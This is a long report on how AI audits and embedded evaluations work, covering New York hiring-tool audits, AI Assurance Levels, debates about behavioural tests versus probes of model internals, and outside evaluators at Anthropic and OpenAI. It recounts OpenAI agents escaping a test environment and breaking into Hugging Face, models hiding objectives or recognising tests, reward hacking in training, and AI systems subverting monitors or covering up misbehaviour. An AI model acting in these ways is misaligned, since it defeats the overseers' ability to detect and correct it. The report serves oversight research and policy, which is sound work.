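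The city's own example contains an error. Its table for race and ethnicity lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. Its table for combined groups lists only 395 (205 men and 190 women), of whom the tool selected 172. The 13 additional applicants in the first table cannot account for its 32 additional selections. With the figures from the second table, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants falls from 0.97 to 0.84. Anyone can find such an error without seeing the tool, because the rules require employers to publish the counts as well as the ratios.

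Published results are not fully comparable, even though the audits use the same formula. An employer may use an audit that pools its records with those of the vendor's other customers, so the ratio on its website may be a poor measure of its own hiring. The 18 employers in the Cornell study had only 13 different audit reports between them. The city keeps no central register, although Wright and colleagues recommend one, with a standard format.

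This defence justifies a simple calculation, but not letting employers decide whether they need an audit. The city could require an audit of every tool that ranks applicants and collect the results itself, without making each auditor's work any harder. Legislators elsewhere have not necessarily drawn this lesson. Connecticut's new law on hiring tools relies on notices to workers instead of bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

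## AI Assurance Levels and how deep an audit goes

Brundage and colleagues propose giving every audit of a leading AI company one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much the auditors checked for themselves and how much they took on trust. Without a level, the statement "we found no undisclosed training runs" could mean that the auditors inspected every data centre or that they took an executive's word for it.

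Auditors in other industries already make a simpler distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. The top AAL has no counterpart in those audits. Brundage and colleagues took it from arms control treaty verification, where inspectors have to allow for a well-funded party determined to cheat.

### The four levels

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
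|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use | White-box access to all models, full logs, training data | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, plus the hardware itself |
| Access to the company | Organisation chart, written statements, some interviews | Safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision | Full access, with inspections at short notice |
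| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, some red-teaming | Repeating a sample of the company's tests, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Automated monitoring, study of model internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, whistleblower bounties, attacks on the verification tools |
| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | One or more accredited organisations, with specialists | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement |
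| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in policy | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
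| Cannot detect | Capabilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, secret systems, sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties, sabotaged monitoring or chips | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
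| Forecast readiness (January 2026) | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 mainly look for mistakes, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 also look for lies.

Higher levels also require auditors to be more independent. At AAL-1 they only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2 they also have to wait before moving between auditing and working for the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company has to pay them. AAL-4 requires several teams with no shared dependencies, which is sensible given how often the 27 student programs failed together.

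AAL-1 gives auditors more than black-box access. They also see the probabilities the model assigns to words, which is a form of grey-box access, so even this lowest level would be an improvement for most outside evaluators. But Brundage and colleagues admit that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other professions.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims to have disclosed every large training run. This matters because a secret run could produce a model that no outsider has tested. Suppose also that the developer has 100,000 AI chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month.

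At AAL-1, the developer signs a statement about its training. The auditors can query the models they know about, but that cannot reveal another model that nobody has mentioned, so they can honestly report only that the developer made the statement.

At AAL-2, the auditors also get some records of computing use. They might examine one month in six and find that known projects account for all but 4 million of that month's chip-hours. They can ask engineers about the rest. This could expose careless bookkeeping, but the auditors would miss a run in any of the other five months, and forged records could fool them.

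At AAL-3, the auditors have complete logs for every month, with cryptographic evidence of where the logs came from. Any hidden run that month can now have used at most the 4 million unexplained chip-hours, equivalent to about 5,600 chips running non-stop. If the developer has to disclose runs above 10 million chip-hours, no run that large could have fit in that month's gap. But six such months leave 24 million chip-hours unexplained, and a developer could have spread one run across all of them, so the auditors need to add up the gaps. They also have to trust the monitoring equipment and the list of chips.

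At AAL-4, inspectors visit data centres at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting computing power missing from the accounts. The remaining doubt is about methods of cheating that nobody has thought of.

### Recommendations and pilots

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this group could be defined as companies that in the past year have produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

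Neither of these levels can rule out a hidden training run, so anyone relying on such an audit would still be trusting the developer about one of the things that matter most. Brundage and colleagues are hard to blame for this, because when they wrote, they thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. But a company that advertises an AAL-2 audit should explain this limit.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI or might sell such audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They therefore have an interest in the market the proposal would create, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong. The cost figures are also very rough, as the paper says. Automation could make audits cheaper, although auditors might spend the savings on more testing as the risks grow.

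The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, and the most publicised pilot since then tested only one technique that deeper audits could use.

An evaluator who sends questions to a developer's model normally reveals them to the developer, who could train later models on them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. The weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the encrypted questions went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment. One evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit that Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*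 (2026), only AVERI could decrypt and grade its own run. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation with its own questions.

PySyft, the software behind this, had previously handled only small, non-production models in such tests, so using it on a commercial model was progress. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how PySyft managed the submission and approval of each test. But the evaluators were still judging one model by its answers, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also involve internal documents, staff interviews and records of computing use.

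Access was also narrow after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Their visit was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, even though on-site access sounds like a feature of a deep one.

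Other developers may have tried deeper audits with less publicity. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes plans for more audit pilots but says the institute doesn't aim to be the auditor itself. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in October 2026 California was still considering whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. Without an agreed standard, a company and its auditor can largely decide for themselves what counts as AAL-2.

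### Why auditors should examine the company

Auditors can be right about a model and still mislead everyone about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways to make this abstraction error:

- The auditors may examine only the best-behaved system and overlook research prototypes or internal tools with wider permissions.
- The model may stay the same while the developer changes the system around it, for example by relaxing a filter or letting the model use a new tool.
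- Safe parts may make an unsafe whole. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but help with each step when an agent program presents the steps separately.
- The worst weakness may be elsewhere. If a developer guards its public service well but its stored weights badly, a thief can copy the weights and run the model without the filters. At least two frontier developers have had secrets from their AI research stolen.

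Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Auditors can use hardware records to discover models the company hasn't mentioned. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what that person stood to gain, helps auditors decide how much to trust it.

A wider audit can also be less precise. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, warns that results vary for more reasons when an evaluation expands from a model to a system, then to several interacting agents. New York's narrow hiring audits are more precise but leave out much more.

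Auditors can have some of both if they look at the whole company when deciding which claims matter, then test each claim as narrowly as possible. The risk is that they will choose claims because they are easy to test.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes this scope as the most expansive in the literature, but notes that nobody had proposed auditing whether the people involved understand their systems. An engineer could truthfully tell an interviewer that he followed the release procedure and still not know what the code he approved does. This will presumably become more common as AI systems write more of the code.

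### When a certificate should lapse

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate should be suspended or downgraded until auditors have reviewed the change. A fixed expiry date is a simpler alternative.

Suppose auditors issue separate certificates for two claims in March. One claim is that a model with its filters on doesn't help novices make biological weapons, and the other is that the head of safety can block a release. In April, the developer connects the model to a service that orders laboratory supplies. The biology certificate should lapse that day, but the head of safety can still block a release. In June, she resigns and the company leaves her post empty. The governance certificate should then lapse too, even if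 the model hasn't changed since April. A single certificate covering both claims would lapse too soon for one or last too long for the other.

Audits should therefore follow different schedules. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases when they happen, and using software to monitor settings that can change at any moment.

Deciding which changes are material is harder. Financial auditors use monetary thresholds, but there is no agreement on how large an improvement in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit. If every small update cancels a certificate, auditors will spend most of their time on re-audits and companies will be tempted to call their changes minor. New York's employers decide for themselves whether the audit law covers them, with discouraging results. It would be safer to set the triggers in advance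 and let auditors check for them in the logs. AAL-1 auditors don't have continuous monitoring, so their certificates should probably expire after weeks, not a year.

### How deep and of what

An assurance level describes how deep an audit goes, but a reader also needs to know what the auditors examined. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing large language models in three layers: the governance of the company that makes a model, the model itself, and the applications that use it. Each layer is a different thing to audit, not an extra check on the same rule.

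An audit of any of the three can be shallow or deep. An auditor could spend a year studying a model's weights without learning that the sales department can waive the safety review.

Brundage and colleagues cite and build on earlier layered approaches of this kind, but they add computing hardware to the scope and leave out companies that merely build products on someone else's model. They do say that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if the underlying model has had its own audit.

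The findings from one audit should help set the questions for the next. Suppose governance auditors discover that a developer trains special versions of its models for large customers, but its release committee reviews only the public ones. They tell the model auditors, who test one of the special versions. It answers questions about dangerous pathogens that the public model refuses, so only a separate filter stops those answers from reaching users.

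The application auditors at a drug company therefore know to check the filter, and they find that the company switched it off because it kept blocking legitimate research. They should report this to the governance auditors, who can ask why the developer lets customers switch it off. If the three teams had never spoken, one could have truthfully reported that the committee met, another that the public model refused, and the third that the drug company's software worked as advertised.

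*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) combines an audit's findings by giving the system the lowest rating that any stage of its lifecycle receives. A system with stage ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 2 gets a 2, even though the average is 3.5. A stage that auditors can't assess for lack of access gets a 1, the worst rating, so a company can't raise its overall rating by hiding a bad stage. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

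### Auditors on the payroll

A company can also employ its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these auditors report directly to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. This is already standard in banks and listed companies. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should make someone responsible for this kind of assurance, and an internal audit team could take on that role.

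The proposal covers models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and governance. Gomez and colleagues think findings about models are the most expensive to produce and go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual model audits.

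Gomez and colleagues divide the information auditors might need into four classes:

- structural, such as policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as internal reports and the design of safety controls
- operational, such as staff interviews and incident records
- technical, such as code, logs and model tests

A company can give different auditors different access. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an in-house chief audit executive work with outside specialists. For example, the executive's team might read the code, while an outside governance expert is limited to reading policies and interviewing staff. This would expose fewer secrets than having an outside firm do the whole audit, but it might look less independent.

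Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to give credible assurance by themselves. That seems right, since the auditee pays their salaries. But internal auditors are there every day, so they can notice changes that should make a certificate lapse. Outside auditors could save time by using their work, as long as they repeat a random sample of it, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If outside auditors copied the work unchecked, one mistake could end up in both audits.

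### What behavioural tests can't establish

Brundage and colleagues ask for deeper access as the level of assurance rises. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that for some claims, tests of behaviour are not enough however well evaluators carry them out. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control.
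2. The evidence they get consists mainly of test results and documents.
3. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it can produce the same results as a model without one.
4. Test results therefore can't verify that a hidden objective is absent.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, even though the claim may still be true.

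To show how common this is, they compare 21 governance instruments with the access that evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely had in 2024 and 2025. Seventeen are laws, guidelines and similar documents that governments adopted or strengthened after 2019. The other four, including a vetoed California bill, are included for comparison. They rate an instrument green if evaluators have the access needed for the evidence it accepts, amber if better access arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access isn't in use at scale. Of the seven instruments they discuss most, California's SB 53 is red, Singapore's testing scheme is partly green, and the other five are amber.

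These colours are less objective than they look. For the Council of Europe's AI convention, the table lists only behavioural evidence, which evaluators can already collect, yet it rates the convention amber. It lists the same evidence for California's law and the EU's AI Act, but rates one red and the other amber. The ratings seem to reflect what it would take to prove a model safe more than what each instrument accepts as evidence. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding involves judgement and report that the overall result holds under reasonable changes to it. Even so, the table is weak support for step 1, because a law that can be satisfied with test results and documents may not require proof.

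Step 3 is correct, but evidence can be useful without being proof. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model with one would conceal it throughout their tests half the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has a hidden objective falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%.

If such a model would always conceal its objective, the chance stays at 10% after it passes. How informative the tests are therefore depends on how well models can recognise them. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may well be better at this, which would strengthen Seth and Sankarapu's argument.

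They want evaluators to supplement behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. One source is a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts something about a model, such as whether it is being deceptive, from its internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

Those figures are impressive, but an auditor would still face many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 answers are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 of them will also flag 999 honest answers, so about 91% of its alarms will be false. A probe may also miss kinds of deception absent from its training data.

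In another experiment, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much it gained from looking inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

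### Licensing a surgeon without reading her mind

*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, in effect gives the opposing case. It accepts that evidence from inside a model is valuable, but denies that regulators should insist on it before allowing a system into use:

1. An AI system can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment with consultants, AI improved their work on many tasks, but on one it made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Regulators should therefore approve particular uses, not a model in general.
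2. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how their minds work. They rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.
3. Understanding a system's internals doesn't ensure that anyone can control its behaviour. In one clinical study, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting a hazard in a model's internal activity and the model's behaviour reflecting it.
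4. Regulators should therefore base approval on outside checks of a particular use, with internal evidence as one input.

The proposed standard has six conditions: the system is used only within an approved area, its outputs are checked in some way, someone monitors it for failures, a named party is responsible for it, affected people have a way to appeal, and there is a procedure for withdrawing it. Each condition scores 1 if it is met and 0 if it isn't, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A hospital that meets five conditions but has no procedure for withdrawing the system gets a 0, so it can't use the system.

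The surgeon comparison works fairly well for medicine, credit and hiring, the sort of uses the paper discusses. A hospital can count bad outcomes and stop a surgeon from operating. But that safeguard is little use against a model that might help cause a catastrophe, because the first bad outcome could be the catastrophe. Examiners also know a lot about human beings before they examine a particular surgeon, and they seldom have to worry that she can tell which patients are part of the exam. And a single model may repeat the same mistake in thousands of hospitals, while a surgeon works in one operating theatre at a time.

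The argument relies on monitoring that is often missing in practice. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a prospective study of the device's performance after release. The 53-point gap also partly supports Seth and Sankarapu, since an auditor who looked only at the model's outputs would have missed hazards that were detectable in its internal activity.

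The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow claims with moderate stakes, such as claims about demographic bias. *The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that a model's internals can provide distinctive evidence of hidden objectives. A regulator could reasonably license an X-ray-reading tool based on its track record while refusing to treat passing behavioural tests as proof that a frontier model has no hidden objective. The regulator would still have to decide whether to allow such a model into use before anyone can produce that proof, which neither argument settles.

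### Buying access with data

Goyal and colleagues used experiments to study how much access auditors need. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how deep each auditor's access to a model went, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. They then looked for combinations that performed equally well, which would show when one resource can replace another.

The auditors had three tasks. One was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Another was to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's response to a query with its response to a different one. The last was to tell when any of four large language models was lying.

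More queries and larger auditors helped most with the fairness gap. Seeing inside the model was decisive for detecting swapped responses. For detecting lies, initial access to the model's hidden layers was crucial, and deeper access added little. On kinds of lies the auditors had not trained on, more access didn't always help, but a larger auditor did.

The first two tasks used small models trained for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. Other methods might also make better use of the same access. None of the tasks required finding a hidden objective, the case that matters most to Seth and Sankarapu.

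Still, the results suggest that auditors should negotiate access separately for each claim. New York's auditors of hiring software would probably gain more from complete applicant records than from inspecting the software. An auditor who suspects a developer of swapping answers has much more reason to insist on seeing the model's internals, even in an audit that aims only for AAL-1.

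## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave one team nearly the same access as its own staff, while OpenAI divided the work among four organisations and gave each less access. Both companies had promised to do something like this after a summer in which their AI systems repeatedly behaved in ways they didn't expect.

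### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July. It investigated the incident itself and also let in three outside researchers. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI and the outside researchers published their findings on 26 August.

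OpenAI at first allowed METR's two researchers on site for only two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR accepts no payment for assessing the risks of frontier AI, so the researchers at least did not depend on OpenAI for a fee.

According to the published findings, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR also said the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. An outside view on this was useful because OpenAI had an obvious stake in the conclusion.

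The agreement between OpenAI and the outside evaluators is less reassuring than it looks, because both relied on OpenAI's records, and METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

The outsiders also had far more material than three people could read. They acknowledged in their report that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The researchers deserve credit for admitting this, since readers can discount the findings accordingly. But some of their evidence was an AI's summary of the auditee's records, so its accuracy depended on both the AI and the auditee.

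The review also covered only one incident. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A six-day review that starts after one break-in gives an evaluator no chance to find the other 79 alleged incidents.

### Why evaluators wanted to be inside

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It gave three reasons for thinking the problem is general:

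- A model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company as much as the model, such as whether its monitoring covers everything the model does internally.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

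The usual terms for outside tests were also restrictive. In June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access through an interface to its GPT-5.6 Sol model, including a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. It also answered some written questions. METR had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR disclosed all this at the top of the summary, but readers couldn't tell what it would have contained if OpenAI's approval hadn't been required.

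SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got only four, NPR reports. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses the terms gets no access.

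### Anthropic starts with a business partner

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI progress, with embedded evaluators as the first step in his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

A few days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The work includes attacking Anthropic's models to find faults, assessing whether the models behave as intended and testing their safeguards. Accenture will carry out the work with Faculty, an AI company it bought this year. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Clubic, a French technology site.

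Accenture was an odd choice of independent evaluator because it already works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. A damaging report could hurt Accenture's own sales. NPR notes that the two companies didn't address this potential conflict in their press releases.

Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the first phase. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one requirement for evaluators, and defines it as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic could reply that Accenture is large enough not to need the money. Anthropic also thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work, which would resemble the central pool in Gujarat.

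On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Their pledges include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. That wording is presumably broad enough to cover both Accenture and a team of three researchers with six days on site.

### METR moves in

Anthropic's second arrangement was much stronger. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

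The negotiations were difficult because both Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access.

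Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions | None named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Newer evaluators start with less access and less freedom to publish, while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. Limiting their access is reasonable, but the restrictions on publishing are harder to justify, because an evaluator who has seen little confidential information has little to leak.

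SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it can't publish the review without Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic approved only favourable reviews, outsiders would see the same pattern as in New York's hiring audits, where employers can withhold bad results. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this. It let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report, and says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

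### What METR can't see and what it can't print

Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though the company says it will generally try to share details when a question requires them.

Anthropic has some grounds for caution. METR reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's embedded team works separately from the rest of the organization, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

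Excluding customer data may matter more to safety than excluding architecture. If customers had found a way to misuse a model, the best evidence would probably be in their conversations with it, and METR would have to rely on Anthropic's summary of them.

Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it has set in advance. Suppose METR finds that a monitoring tool failed during a training run, and the evidence reveals how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic could make METR remove the training details if they fell into one of these categories, but not the finding that the tool had failed. If METR thought the redactions went too far, it could say so publicly without revealing what had been removed.

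Readers would then at least know about the disagreement, but they couldn't tell who was right because they couldn't see the missing passage. An independent referee with access to both versions could settle such disputes.

This is a large improvement on METR's earlier work at Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that, to review the company's February risk report, METR had a copy with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had to choose its questions without knowing what else was in the files. An embedded evaluator can often look up the answer, and may find a problem he would never have thought to ask about.

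### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies routinely ask for the same thing, since a public description of an unfixed flaw may help attackers.

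On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as a pilot. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it will assess | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected models, some training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, behaviour they flagged, some researchers |
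| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests and monitors missed | Saved copies of the model from that run, records of what it did in training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

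Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It can also reward cheating if cheating earns a high score, so it is sensible for METR to look there. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

Apollo's assessment is the most clearly defined. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the mechanisms that control them. It will assess four claims:

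1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose models made ten attempts at subversion during internal use, each with an independent 90% chance of detection. At least one would almost certainly be detected, so clean records would be strong evidence that there had been no attempts. If each had only a 5% chance of detection, all ten would go unnoticed about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and clean records would be very weak evidence. They would be weaker still if the attempts were similar, because monitors that missed one would tend to miss the others. Apollo therefore needs a decent estimate of how well detection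 works before it can conclude much from a search that finds nothing.

### Conversations with staff

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't report a problem to the team without OpenAI finding out.

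Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was off for a weekend. Apollo could look for a gap in the tool's records and publish the gap if it found one. If it didn't, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said.

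Under the agreed rule, OpenAI can keep any fact private if its only source is a conversation. Some of the most useful facts about a company, such as whether managers put pressure on the safety team, may never appear in a document. The rule has some merit, because one engineer's recollection can be wrong and a company should have a chance to correct it. But Apollo could have dealt with that by publishing the recollection alongside the company's reply.

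OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal. METR has a similar right at Anthropic. This right is valuable because readers would learn more from a report that states "we could not assess the third claim because OpenAI withheld the logs" than from a vague report based on full access.

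### Four tasks and one set of records

The four assessors are meant to do different jobs. METR looks for bad behaviour in what models have done, Transluce examines the tests that should catch it, and Goodfire studies what goes on inside the models. Apollo does some of each, but only for subversion. The assessors' methods also differ enough that one might find what another misses.

However, all four evaluators work on whether OpenAI's models are aligned and whether OpenAI would notice if they weren't. None is assigned to check whether a model could help make a biological weapon, whether thieves could steal its weights or who can overrule the safety team. Mowshowitz adds that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main function. Other evaluators may cover some of this, as SecureBio does for biology, but someone who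 heard that four independent organisations had assessed OpenAI might assume they had covered much more.

The assessors also share sources. Apollo and METR will both use the output of OpenAI's monitoring, so an incident that the monitors failed to record could be missing from both assessments. Apollo and Transluce will both use results from OpenAI's own tests. Each can also run its own tests, which is the best protection against a flaw in the records, though OpenAI selects which models they test.

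Goodfire's role is different, and "assessor" may be the wrong word for it. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and part of its task is to help them debug and improve the models. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer. But under New York's rules for hiring tools, someone who helped develop a tool can't be its independent auditor, and the same principle should apply here. Goodfire would be poorly placed to judge whether its own fixes had worked.

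Anthropic and OpenAI have made opposite choices. METR's six people at Anthropic can follow a problem from a training run to a risk report to the person who approved it, but they are a single team with the same habits. OpenAI's assessors bring more people and more methods, but each must stay within its agreed scope. If Transluce found a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't test for, the obvious next step would be for METR to search the training records for it, but OpenAI would have to let them share findings while both are still working.

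### Doubts about METR's independence

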